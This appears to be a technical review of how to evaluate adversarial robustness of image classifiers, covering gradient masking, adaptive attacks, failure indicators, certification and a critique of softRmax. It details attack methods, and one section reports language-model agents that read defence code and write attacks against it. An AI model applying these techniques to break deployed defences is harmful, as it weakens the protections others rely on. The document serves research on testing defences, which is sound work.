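An ensemble defence based on error-correcting codes illustrates the second step. Each of its networks ended in a sigmoid. The defence took the logarithm of the sigmoids' outputs, combined the results and applied softmax. The attack's cross-entropy then took another logarithm, which made the whole calculation numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched to the logit margin, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the originally reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts lowered accuracy to under 5%.

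Attacking the k-winners-take-all network required an approximate gradient. The network's activation function keeps only the largest values in each layer, so tiny changes to the image make the loss jump, and the gradient at a single point does not capture these jumps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients at 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, which revealed the overall slope.

The fourth step matters most for defences that add a detector. One rejected any picture whose logits changed too much under random noise. PGD on cross-entropy fooled the classifier but made it abnormally confident, which let the detector flag the attack. Raising the loss further would have made detection easier. Tramèr and colleagues instead moved the picture's logits towards those of an ordinary photograph from another class. When they also averaged the attack over the noise, the classifier got every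 attacked picture wrong and the detector rejected none.

They advise studying the attack loss first when a network was trained with an unusual loss. To attack a network that classifies pictures by their distance to fixed class centres, for instance, they directly minimised the distance to each wrong centre. A common mistake in the papers they examined was reusing an adaptive attack that had worked on an earlier defence.

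### AI systems that build adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences they tested. This conclusion no longer holds in general, because language-model agents can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents can attack defences against adversarial examples. It includes 51 implementations of defences from research code and 24 rewritten as clean teaching exercises. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images and must return altered images within the perturbation budget. The attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of what it was on the original images.

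The agents did better when they worked in four stages. Of the 51 research defences, the best single agent in the first version of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed each stage for the following number:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on a picture and obtain its output | 31 |
| Make this computation differentiable | 22 |
| Mount a successful FGSM attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a successful PGD attack | 11 |

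Masked gradients caused failures at several stages. In one case, the agent gave a non-differentiable operation an invented gradient, the sum of the picture's pixels, which provided no useful direction of attack. When the gradients existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the right fix. Old code was another obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow. Giving the agents the paper that described the defence didn't help. The models might have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, but giving them the attack paper directly made little difference either.

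The success rates rose within months. In the conference version of July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the exercises, and that a combination of agents broke 37% and 87% respectively. These figures probably understate what newer agents can do.

Agents have also begun to invent attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), their white-box attacks on language models outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes this kind of automated search as a minimum test for new defences.

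## Checks that separate real from apparent robustness

An attack may fail because the network is robust or because the attack is poor, but some results would be impossible or very unlikely if the attack worked properly. Athalye and colleagues listed five of these warning signs in 2018, and Carlini and colleagues expanded the list in 2019 into a checklist for testing defences. Carlini and colleagues warn against following the checklist blindly. Some useless defences would probably pass every item, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest known at the time, did not pass them all.

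### More steps, more restarts, larger budgets

An attack that stops too early misses adversarial examples, so Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, gradient attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though a few networks have needed a million. Starting the attack from ten or more random points also helps.

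If accuracy is still falling at the last doubling of attack steps, the reported accuracy is too high. A plateau is harder to interpret, because an attack that starts from a zero gradient, as on many of the ballot pictures, gives the same result after 20 steps as after 20,000. *MemLoss* (2025), which reuses old adversarial examples in adversarial training, found that extra steps and restarts barely lowered accuracy and took this as a sign that its network did not mask gradients. Its AutoAttack results are better evidence of this than the plateau.

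Raising the perturbation budget gives a firmer test because we know what accuracy to expect at large budgets. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than random guessing. With a budget of 1, the full range used in the ballot experiments, accuracy should reach zero. Accuracy that levels off well above these limits, or rises with the budget at any point, is suspicious.

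This check needs an iterated attack. *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark of networks with binary weights, found that stronger white-box attacks brought accuracy close to zero as the budget grew, but FGSM left every network at about 10%. *ARBiBench* attributes this to the weakness of a single step, not to masking. Passing the check at a budget of 1 is also weak evidence that the attack works at 8/255, since a large step may carry the image out of a flat region that a small step cannot escape. The whole curve of accuracy against budget is therefore more informative than its endpoint.

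### Comparing one attack with another

An iterated attack should be stronger than a single-step one. If FGSM does better than PGD, PGD has probably got stuck. On one ballot classifier, for example, FGSM reduced accuracy to 0% while APGD on cross-entropy left it at 100%. PGD doing better than FGSM is only mildly reassuring, because a saturated network can make both attacks fail equally.

If a query-based attack beats a white-box gradient attack, that is strong evidence of gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two attacks image by image, because an average can hide images that only the weaker attack breaks. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) reports an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that passed this check, with 42% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 53% under a version that estimated gradients from the network's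 outputs.

A model can pass this check too easily if the query-based attack is weak. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tested classifiers that score a picture by its similarity to training examples. It used SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from outputs at random nearby points. SPSA did worse than PGD on all but one type of model, and the paper concludes that the other types do not mask gradients. But SPSA used only 16 or 32 samples per estimate on pictures with 784 pixels, so it might have done worse than PGD even where PGD did badly.

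Most query-based attacks also use the output probabilities, which saturation can make useless. Hard-label attacks need only the predicted class. The Boundary Attack, for example, starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. An output function that preserves the order of the logits cannot affect such attacks. This makes them particularly suitable for checking whether robustness is real, although black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries per image.

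Transfer attacks reuse adversarial examples computed on another network. Carlini and colleagues suggest using one source network as similar to the target as possible, such as its undefended version, and a second with strong adversarial training. If the transferred examples succeed where direct attacks fail, the direct attacks are flawed. A failed transfer may only mean that the two networks learned different decision boundaries.

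Random search is the crudest comparison. Athalye and colleagues suggest testing at least 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget. If a gradient attack has failed, none of these points should fool the network. Finding none that do is only weak evidence of robustness, because random changes to 3,072 input values rarely combine to push the logits in a harmful direction.

### Temperature, gradients and loss surfaces

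Sweeping the test-time temperature, like the direct search that Raina and colleagues used on text classifiers, can also expose a weak attack. Since temperature doesn't change the predicted class, large differences in measured accuracy must come from the attack. Small differences are normal when there are more than two classes, because temperature changes how the gradient weights the incorrect classes.

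The temperature sweep reveals problems only in attacks that depend on logit scale, such as PGD on cross-entropy. An attack on the logit margin follows the same direction at every temperature, so an unchanged result there is uninformative. The sweep also cannot repair gradients that the network's layers have masked.

Another check is to inspect the gradients directly. *DRIFT* (2025), which filters pictures before classifying them, reports a median input-gradient length of 1.67 and compares the computed slope in ten random directions with the change in loss over a small step. The differences were mostly between 0.001 and 0.01, and the paper concludes that its gradients are informative. But a standard ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so a gradient of length 1.67 has a slope of only about 0.004 in a typical random direction. If the reported differences are absolute, they are about as large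 as the slopes being checked. Even close agreement would not show that the gradients are informative, because in a saturated network both numbers are zero. Large gradients don't rule out masking either, since the masked ImageNet network of Tramèr and colleagues had larger gradients than its ordinary counterpart.

A loss-surface plot usually shows $L(x + a v_1 + b v_2)$ for many values of $a$ and $b$, where $v_1$ points from the original image $x$ to the attack's final point and $v_2$ is chosen separately. A wide plateau suggests vanishing gradients, and a jagged surface suggests gradients that change too quickly to follow. Plotting the logit margin over the same points helps locate the cause. If cross-entropy is flat but the margin slopes, the output function or loss is suppressing the gradient. If both are flat or jagged, the problem is in the layers. A smooth plot is weak evidence, though,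 because it covers only two directions out of thousands.

### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned several of these checks into automatic tests, each with a suggested fix:

| Indicator | When it triggers | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The input gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it | Substitute a usable derivative, or attack the logits |
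| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later point that fails | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the range of the best loss | Change the step size or add steps |
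| Transfer failure | The attack fools a simplified copy but not the real defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the attack loss |

The first two checks run on a few images before the attack, the next three run afterwards, and the last applies if the attack still fails. Silent success was a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

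They re-examined seven defences on 100 test images each. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under the original attack, under two versions of APGD, and after the fixes.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
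| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression (transfer attacks before the fixes) | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Classifier with a rejection class | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

Neither version of APGD was reliable by itself. Cross-entropy failed on the distilled network because of saturation. DLR worked poorly on the rejection classifier, whose scores were often nearly equal, which brought the denominator of the loss close to zero. Some of the drops in accuracy are less impressive than they look, because Pintor and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.5 on MNIST, enough to turn every digit solid grey. High accuracy at that budget proves that the attack was broken, but low accuracy doesn't show how the model would handle smaller changes.

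The k-winners-take-all network still triggered two indicators after the fixes. The warning was justified, since Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced a similar network's accuracy under attack to 0.16%.

The last indicator is harder to interpret. It triggered on between two and five of ten pictures for five well-known robust networks, and on all ten for a sixth. Pintor and colleagues call all these evaluations unreliable, which goes further than the evidence, because an attack can get stuck far from the original picture and still search effectively within the 8/255 limit. The indicator is a reason to try another loss, but it doesn't prove that closer adversarial examples exist. They also note that a stronger attack may exist even when none of the six indicators triggers.

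### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack itself on a problem with a known answer. Their binarisation test modifies the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then checks whether the attack finds it:

1. Take a test picture and draw 999 random points inside the perturbation budget, plus one point at its edge.
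2. Run all of them through every layer of the network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the original picture and the inner points, the other for the edge point. Skip the picture if the layer cannot separate them perfectly.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original network's.
5. Run the original attack and record whether it changes the class.
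6. Run a random search with about as many queries, to see how hard the task was.

An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the pictures. Of thirteen published evaluations, eleven failed. One attack, on a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, scored 4% on the test. It ran with the network's normalisation layers in training mode, so the network changed during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100% on the test and reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 1% or less.

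The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack used the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected an existing mistake. The test cannot reveal this error because its two-class network makes no mistakes on the original pictures. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the task was too easy. Four improved attacks failed the test although they had broken the defences they targeted.

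Researchers can make the test harder, mainly by moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted point. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds. Even a weak attack might eventually pass this way, so an attack's score is of little use unless it is far above that of random search.

The test's two-class design limits what it can check about new output functions and losses. With two classes, cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin falls, so the test cannot expose an attack that raises the loss without causing an error. Nor can it use the DLR loss, which needs at least three classes. However, matching the logit range preserves much of the saturation, and the test can keep an unusual output layer. For a defence that classifies images by their distance to fixed class centres, Zimmermann and colleagues kept two of the centres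 and retrained only the layer that maps features to them.

### A network that AutoAttack could not break

Passing a standard attack suite is not enough to show robustness either. Boytsov and colleagues put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier, and adversarially trained the front end for at most one epoch at a very small learning rate. The front end was fully differentiable and left images almost unchanged, but it masked the gradients. They also built an ensemble that picks one of three such networks at random for each query.

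The table shows accuracy in percent on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255. The classifiers behind the front ends were adversarially trained with a budget of only 2/255.

| Network | No attack | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack added | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.2 | 92.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| Randomised ensemble | 94.4 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |

Square Attack exposed the masking in the single network. It barely affected the ensemble, probably because it compares scores from successive queries, which may come from different networks in an ensemble. Boytsov and colleagues then used a simple adaptive attack. Since the front end hardly changes an image, they ran APGD on the classifier behind it and fed the resulting images to the whole defence.

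AutoAttack failed because masked gradients were combined with noisy scores. Randomness alone does not explain the failure, since on ensembles of three different architectures without front ends, accuracy under AutoAttack was about the same as the individual networks' average accuracy under ordinary PGD. RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, excludes randomised networks, but anyone can run the software on one and overlook its warning. Testing a larger budget would have given reason to doubt the result, because the accuracy of the networks with front ends fell unusually slowly and stayed above zero even at a budget of 1.

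### What a proof adds

Certification proves that an image's distance to the decision boundary exceeds some value, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Gradient masking cannot inflate this bound, because the proof does not depend on whether an attack succeeds.

One method, bound propagation, starts with the range of values each pixel can take within the budget. It then calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output. If the correct logit stays above all others throughout the final range, no attack within the budget can succeed. The check doesn't use the output function or the loss, and multiplying the logits by 10 doesn't change its result.

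The ranges are usually too wide because they ignore how values depend on each other. If $a$ lies between 0 and 1, then $a - a$ is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives −1 to 1. This excess width builds up over many layers, so the method may fail to certify a picture that is robust. Tracking the dependencies gives tighter bounds but takes more computation, and Carlini and colleagues note that exact verification is often infeasible even for modest networks. A new loss may also raise the certified figure by making the network easier to analyse, without moving its actual decision boundary.

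Randomised smoothing scales to networks of any size. It classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The method counts only predicted classes, so saturation has no effect here either.

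The need to estimate $p$ from samples limits the certified radius. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, the lower bound on $p$ at 99.9% confidence is only 0.993, which gives a radius of about $2.46\sigma$. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 includes changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.74. Covering them all with this formula and sample size would require a $\sigma$ of about 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would obscure most pictures. The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it.

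A certificate covers only the images tested, and it is reliable only if the verification software is correct. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

### AUTO-ART's screening measures

AUTO-ART is Talluri's open-source toolkit for automating such evaluations. It offers more than 50 attacks and screens a network with two quick measures before running the computationally intensive attacks.

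The first, called FOSC, is the average length of the input gradient, and AUTO-ART treats a value above 0.1 as a sign of masking. This check can miss saturation, the most common problem with output functions, because saturation shortens the gradient. Multiplying a network's logits by 10 could therefore bring its FOSC below the threshold. Among ten networks from RobustBench, FOSC flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy, but these may have been more sensitive to their input pixels rather than masked. One of them appears to be the fast adversarial training network that Yu and colleagues tested, on which plain PGD with cross-entropy overstated robust accuracy by only about 2.5 points.

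AUTO-ART also compares white-box with black-box attacks and measures how much the gradient changes under noise. It reports masking when at least two of the three signals agree. The full screening caught 11 of 12 known cases (92%, confidence interval 64% to 100%). But Talluri chose the FOSC threshold to reach that rate on those same cases, so the result is not an independent test. It also does not measure false alarms.

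The second measure, RDI, uses no attack. It takes the features from the network's second-to-last layer and computes

$$\text{RDI} = \frac{d_{\text{inter}} - d_{\text{intra}}}{d_{\text{inter}}},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. Here $d_{\text{inter}}$ is the average distance between class centres and $d_{\text{intra}}$ the average distance of pictures from their own centre. Its ranking of the ten networks agreed well with AutoAttack's, with a rank correlation of 0.82. That makes it useful for deciding which of several similar robust networks to test first. It cannot establish robustness, because it never measures how far a small change to the pixels moves the features. An ordinary network with tight, well-separated classes could score highly and still have no robust accuracy. A new loss that pulls each class together would raise RDI almost by design.

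### A test protocol for a changed output function or loss

When only the output function or the loss differs, there is a natural control, the same network with softmax and cross-entropy. The cheapest checks come first:

1. **Establish what changed.** If someone replaced only the output function of a trained network and every input keeps its predicted class, robust accuracy is that of the original network, and no further test is needed.
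2. **Train the control.** Otherwise, train both versions with the same architecture, data, schedule and several random seeds. Fix the norm and budget before attacking either.
3. **Remove the new output function for the attack.** Work with the logits if they give the same predictions. If they don't, as can happen with Taylor or spherical softmax, attack the scores that decide the class.
4. **Look for a lost signal.** Count zero gradients, compare the logit ranges of the two networks, and run PGD on cross-entropy at temperatures from far below 1 to far above it.
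5. **Attack the margin.** Use untargeted and targeted losses that do not saturate, with at least ten random starts, and double the steps until accuracy settles. Add AutoAttack as a baseline.
6. **Draw the accuracy curve.** Raise the budget to 1 and investigate any rise or plateau.
7. **Attack without the network's gradients.** Run Square Attack and a hard-label attack, and transfer examples from the control and from an adversarially trained network.
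8. **Test the attack.** Apply the binarisation test with a loss that works for two classes, and compare the score with random search.
9. **Repair and repeat.** If any check fails, find the cause, design an adaptive attack for it, and return to step 5.
10. **Compare the worst results.** Count a picture as robust only if every attack failed on it, including those from the temperature sweep. Report clean accuracy, the smallest successful changes and, where affordable, certified distances for both networks.

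The claim that the new output function or loss increases robustness is credible only if the advantage over the control remains after step 10 and exceeds the variation between random seeds.

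## Replacing softmax: softRmax and CrossMax

SoftRmax and CrossMax both change how a network turns its logits into a prediction. Initial results for both showed large robustness gains without adversarial training. Adaptive attacks later removed most of the gain claimed for CrossMax. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent attack on softRmax, although one would be easy to run.

### From Gaussians to inverse squared distances

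Wang and Loog presented softRmax in 2022 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. Their derivation starts from another way of reading softmax. The $K$ logits of a picture form a point $z$ in $K$-dimensional space, and each class $i$ has a one-hot vector $e_i$, with a 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Now centre a Gaussian bell curve with unit variance on each of these vectors. At the point $z$, the height of the curve for class $i$ is proportional to

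$$e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|z - e_i\|^2} = e^{-\frac{1}{2}(\|z\|^2 + 1)} \, e^{z_i} .$$

The first factor on the right is the same for every class, so it cancels when each height is divided by the sum of all the heights, leaving softmax.

A Gaussian falls off so quickly that, far from all the centres, the nearest class takes almost all the probability. Wang and Loog consider this overconfident, because a network should be unsure about an input unlike anything in its training data. They therefore replace the Gaussian with an inverse squared distance, modelled on the slowly falling tails of the Cauchy distribution:

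$$q_i = \frac{1/d_i}{\sum_j 1/d_j}, \qquad d_i = \|z - e_i\|^2 = \|z\|^2 + 1 - 2z_i .$$

The last expression shows that the class with the largest logit always has the smallest distance and therefore the highest probability. SoftRmax and softmax predict the same class from the same logits, so softRmax can move the decision boundary only through training.

Softmax and softRmax differ in how confidence depends on the logits. With two classes and logits of (0.9, 0.1), the squared distances to (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 0.02 and 1.62, and softRmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.988. With logits of (10, 0), the squared distances are 81 and 101, and the probability falls to 0.555. The cross-entropy loss therefore rises from 0.012 to 0.589, even though the logit margin grows from 0.8 to 10. With softmax, the probability of the correct class would rise from 0.690 to 0.99995.

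The gradient of cross-entropy with softRmax has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = 2\left(\frac{q_k}{d_k} - \frac{y_k}{d_y}\right) + 2 z_k \left(\frac{1}{d_y} - \sum_j \frac{q_j}{d_j}\right) .$$

The first part resembles $p - y$, so an attack that follows it lowers the correct logit and raises the others. The second part multiplies every logit by the same number. That number is positive whenever the correct logit is the largest, so following this part pushes all the logits away from zero. At (0.9, 0.1), the total is (−0.136, 0.136), which is a sensible direction for an attack. At (10, 0), it is (0.0108, 0.0088). An attacker who could move the logits freely along this gradient would raise the correct one faster than the wrong one, so the margin would grow as the loss increased.

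This can happen to well-fitted images too. Near the correct class's one-hot vector, the loss is approximately $\frac{K-1}{2}\|z - e_y\|^2$, so it depends on how far the logits are from that vector but not on whether they have moved towards another class. If the correct logit is 1.05 and the other is 0, the gradient is about (0.046, 0.001), and a step along it raises the correct logit further above the other. In a real network, the layers limit how the logits can move, so the input gradient may still help the attack, but the loss guides it poorly.

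### Low confidence and wider margins

Wang and Loog give two reasons why softRmax should make a network more robust. The first, which they call conservativeness, is that the probability of every class approaches $1/K$ as an input moves far away from the training data. In a softmax network, moving a correctly classified image deeper into its own class's region does not raise the loss, so a gradient attack moves it towards the decision boundary instead. With softRmax, moving the image away from the training data also raises the loss, so an attack may move it in that direction without changing the predicted class.

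Wang and Loog don't consider this gradient obfuscation, a term they reserve for unnecessarily rough losses that trap attacks in local optima. SoftRmax's loss is smooth and has a different shape. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition, under which a defence masks its gradients if they do not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Wang and Loog's first explanation fits this definition closely. The robustness it describes lasts only while the attacker maximises softRmax's own loss.

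The second explanation would mean a real gain in robustness. Since training pulls the logits towards one-hot vectors, the network can't keep lowering its loss by making its weights larger, as a softmax network can, so it has to move the boundary away from the data. In Wang and Loog's two-dimensional examples, softRmax produced wider margins than softmax. The argument is weaker for a deep network, because small logits don't guarantee a distant boundary. The logits could still move from one class's one-hot vector to another's when the pixels change only slightly.

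To test the second explanation on images, Wang and Loog introduced the magnitude-margin ratio,

$$R = \frac{m}{M} ,$$

where $M$ is the logit margin and $m$ is the average size of the slopes, over all pixel values, of the difference between the correct logit and the strongest wrong one. If all $n$ pixel values change by $\epsilon$ in the most harmful direction, the linear approximation predicts that the margin falls by $\epsilon m n$. A lower ratio therefore suggests a more robust network. Apart from the factor $n$, $R$ is the reciprocal of the first-order boundary distance to the strongest wrong class.

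SoftRmax networks had lower ratios than softmax networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is better evidence than a small loss gradient, because the ratio does not depend on logit scale or on the derivative of the output function. But the ratio uses only the slopes at the original picture. SoftRmax training draws all pictures of a class towards the same point, which could flatten the logits around the pictures and leave steeper slopes further out. The ratio would then make the boundary seem further away than it is.

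### Results under FGSM and BIM

Wang and Loog trained pairs of networks that differed only in the output function. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and a pretrained ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100. They also tested a version of MNIST with only the digits 3 and 7. The table gives the networks' accuracies in percent under ten-step BIM for two values of $\epsilon$.

| Dataset and output function | Clean | FGSM, 0.1 | FGSM, 0.3 | BIM, 0.1 | BIM, 0.3 |
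|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 3 and 7, softmax | 99.75 | 77.18 | 18.69 | 71.64 | 0.24 |
| MNIST 3 and 7, softRmax | 99.95 | 95.88 | 88.71 | 94.90 | 66.24 |
| MNIST, softmax | 96.80 | 48.30 | 0.41 | 53.49 | 0.02 |
| MNIST, softRmax | 97.78 | 75.55 | 49.30 | 69.73 | 33.94 |
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 80.31 | 17.62 | 13.95 | 10.39 | 4.83 |
| CIFAR-10, softRmax | 80.28 | 49.93 | 41.03 | 44.25 | 18.11 |
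| CIFAR-100, softmax | 61.43 | 11.23 | 6.78 | 1.94 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-100, softRmax | 61.04 | 19.31 | 11.04 | 9.06 | 2.16 |

SoftRmax was more accurate than softmax in every column that reports an attack, and its clean accuracy was almost as high. However, the attacks were weak. On MNIST at 0.1, the softmax network kept 53.5% accuracy under BIM but only 48.3% under single-step FGSM, even though BIM is iterated and should be the stronger attack.

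One likely cause is the step size. Wang and Loog set it to $\epsilon$ divided by the number of steps, so a pixel value reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout the attack. If an early step goes in the wrong direction, the remaining steps can't make up the lost distance.

The same choice weakens their main argument against masking. They increased the number of BIM steps on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy levelled off much higher for softRmax than for softmax. But under this rule, adding steps makes each step shorter, and the total distance a pixel value can move stays at $\epsilon$. The plateau shows that taking smaller steps over the same distance doesn't help. A longer search, or one that maximises a different loss, might still succeed.

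The low confidence is well supported. On MNIST, FGSM with an $\epsilon$ of 100 made the softmax network assign a probability of 1 to a wrong class for every picture, while the softRmax network's confidence in its wrong answers stayed near that of a random guess. With an $\epsilon$ of 100, the input is no longer a picture of a digit, so the result isn't evidence of resistance to small changes. The low confidence could still be useful for flagging unusual inputs.

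### The average-sample attack

To separate their two explanations, Wang and Loog needed an attack that would not push pictures outwards. Their average-sample attack computes the mean training picture of every class in advance. To move a picture from class $y$ towards class $t$, it adds the sign of the difference between the two means:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{Avg}_t - \mathrm{Avg}_y) .$$

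The attack uses neither gradients nor the network's outputs, and it applies the same change to every picture with the same pair of classes. Wang and Loog compared it on MNIST with a targeted gradient attack, which they ran once with full access to the network and once on a substitute network trained to imitate it. Averaged over the ten digits, the accuracies in percent were as follows:

| Targeted attack | Softmax | SoftRmax |
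|---|---|---|
| White-box gradients | 10.9 | 52.0 |
| Gradients from a substitute network | 33.4 | 62.6 |
| Average-sample | 25.0 | 47.8 |

The white-box attack was by far the strongest against softmax, but the average-sample attack beat it against softRmax on eight of the ten digits. Wang and Loog conclude that the conservative tail provides robustness, since an attack that avoids the tail does better. They also argue that gradient masking can't be the reason, because the substitute attack was weaker than the white-box one.

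The first observation undercuts the second. If an attack with no knowledge of the network beats one that has its exact gradients, those gradients are misleading the attack, which usually counts as strong evidence of gradient masking. The substitute attack wasn't always weaker than the white-box attack. On pictures of the digit 2, it lowered softRmax's accuracy to 50.4%, while the white-box attack lowered it to 54.0%.

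SoftRmax leads softmax 47.8% to 25.0% under the average-sample attack, which is better evidence of a real gain because the attack doesn't depend on the loss. But the attack is very crude, since it applies one fixed change for each pair of classes, and an attempt to reproduce softRmax's lead failed.

### Ingendaa's reproduction

For a bachelor's thesis supervised by Loog, Ingendaa (2024), in *Analysis and exploration of polynomial activation function*, repeated most of these experiments and added a dataset of clothing pictures, Fashion-MNIST. The CIFAR-10 comparison used a pretrained VGG16, because training from scratch had failed for both output functions. These are some of the resulting accuracies, in percent:

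| Dataset and output function | FGSM, 0.1 | BIM, 0.1 | BIM, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, softmax | 96.48 | 92.25 | 43.77 |
| MNIST, softRmax | 95.91 | 59.32 | 12.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, softmax | 36.71 | 47.46 | 6.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST, softRmax | 60.30 | 63.53 | 28.38 |
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 25.57 | 6.32 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, softRmax | 59.92 | 50.97 | 21.76 |
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 11.30 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
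| CIFAR-100, softRmax | 17.98 | 8.96 | 2.72 |

The CIFAR results agree fairly well with the original ones, but on MNIST softRmax did far worse than softmax under BIM. The average-sample result also reversed, with softmax keeping 92.7% accuracy on MNIST and softRmax only 82.6%.

Ingendaa also attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with 50 steps of BIM instead of ten. SoftRmax's accuracy fell from 51.0% to 26.3%, and softmax's fell from 6.3% to 0.6%. Ingendaa takes the remaining gap as a strong sign that softRmax does not rely on masking. But softRmax's accuracy nearly halved between ten and 50 steps, which suggests that it does rely on masking, or at least that the attack was stopped too early. A longer attack may reduce accuracy well below 26.3%.

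Wang and Loog don't state the units of $\epsilon$, which are needed to compare these figures with other defences. Pixel values conventionally lie between 0 and 1. Torchattacks, a software library of attacks, takes images in this range and sets the default budget for FGSM to 8/255, or 0.031. If Wang and Loog also used this range, their smaller budget of 0.1 was more than three times the standard one for CIFAR-10, and it would be remarkable for an ordinary network to keep 44% accuracy at that budget.

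Ingendaa instead standardised the pixels, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and found the same step in Wang and Loog's published code. The standard deviation of CIFAR-10 pixel values is roughly 0.2 to 0.25, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 in standardised units is about 5 to 6 of the 255 brightness steps, and 0.3 is about 15 to 19. The smaller budget would then be slightly below the standard 8/255.

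A difference in units may also explain the disagreement on MNIST. The standard deviation there is about 0.31, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.3 in standardised units is less than 0.1 on the usual scale. BIM at 0.3 reduced the accuracy of Wang and Loog's softmax network to 0.02% but Ingendaa's only to 43.8%, as we would expect if Wang and Loog had not standardised their MNIST images. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why softRmax did worse.

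### Black-box attacks and smallest changes

Ingendaa's targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern as the average-sample results on MNIST. With white-box gradients, the attack left softRmax with 50.6% accuracy and softmax with 12.3%. With gradients from a substitute network, the figures were 41.2% and 44.1%. SoftRmax lost its large lead, and the substitute's gradients reduced its accuracy more than its own did. Ingendaa concludes that softRmax suits applications that need protection from white-box attacks. This is wrong because a white-box attacker can also run every black-box attack, so resisting one particular gradient attack does not protect a model from that attacker.

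The strongest evidence for softRmax comes from DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. Ingendaa ran it on the raw logits, so the attack did not use softRmax's derivative. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted class, so it provides a comparison without gradients. The table gives the average L2 size of the changes as a percentage of the image's L2 norm. A larger percentage suggests a more distant decision boundary.

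| Dataset | DeepFool, softmax | DeepFool, softRmax | Boundary Attack, softmax | Boundary Attack, softRmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.3 | 19.3 | 13.2 | 10.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.6 | 8.0 | not completed | not completed |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.4 | 24.7 | not completed | not completed |

DeepFool needed larger changes to fool every softRmax network than to fool its softmax counterpart, about five times larger on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, however, the Boundary Attack fooled softRmax with much smaller changes than DeepFool had, and smaller than those it needed for softmax. On Fashion-MNIST, a second measure, the mean squared change, slightly favoured softmax. The Boundary Attack was too slow for the CIFAR images, where softRmax's advantage under DeepFool was largest.

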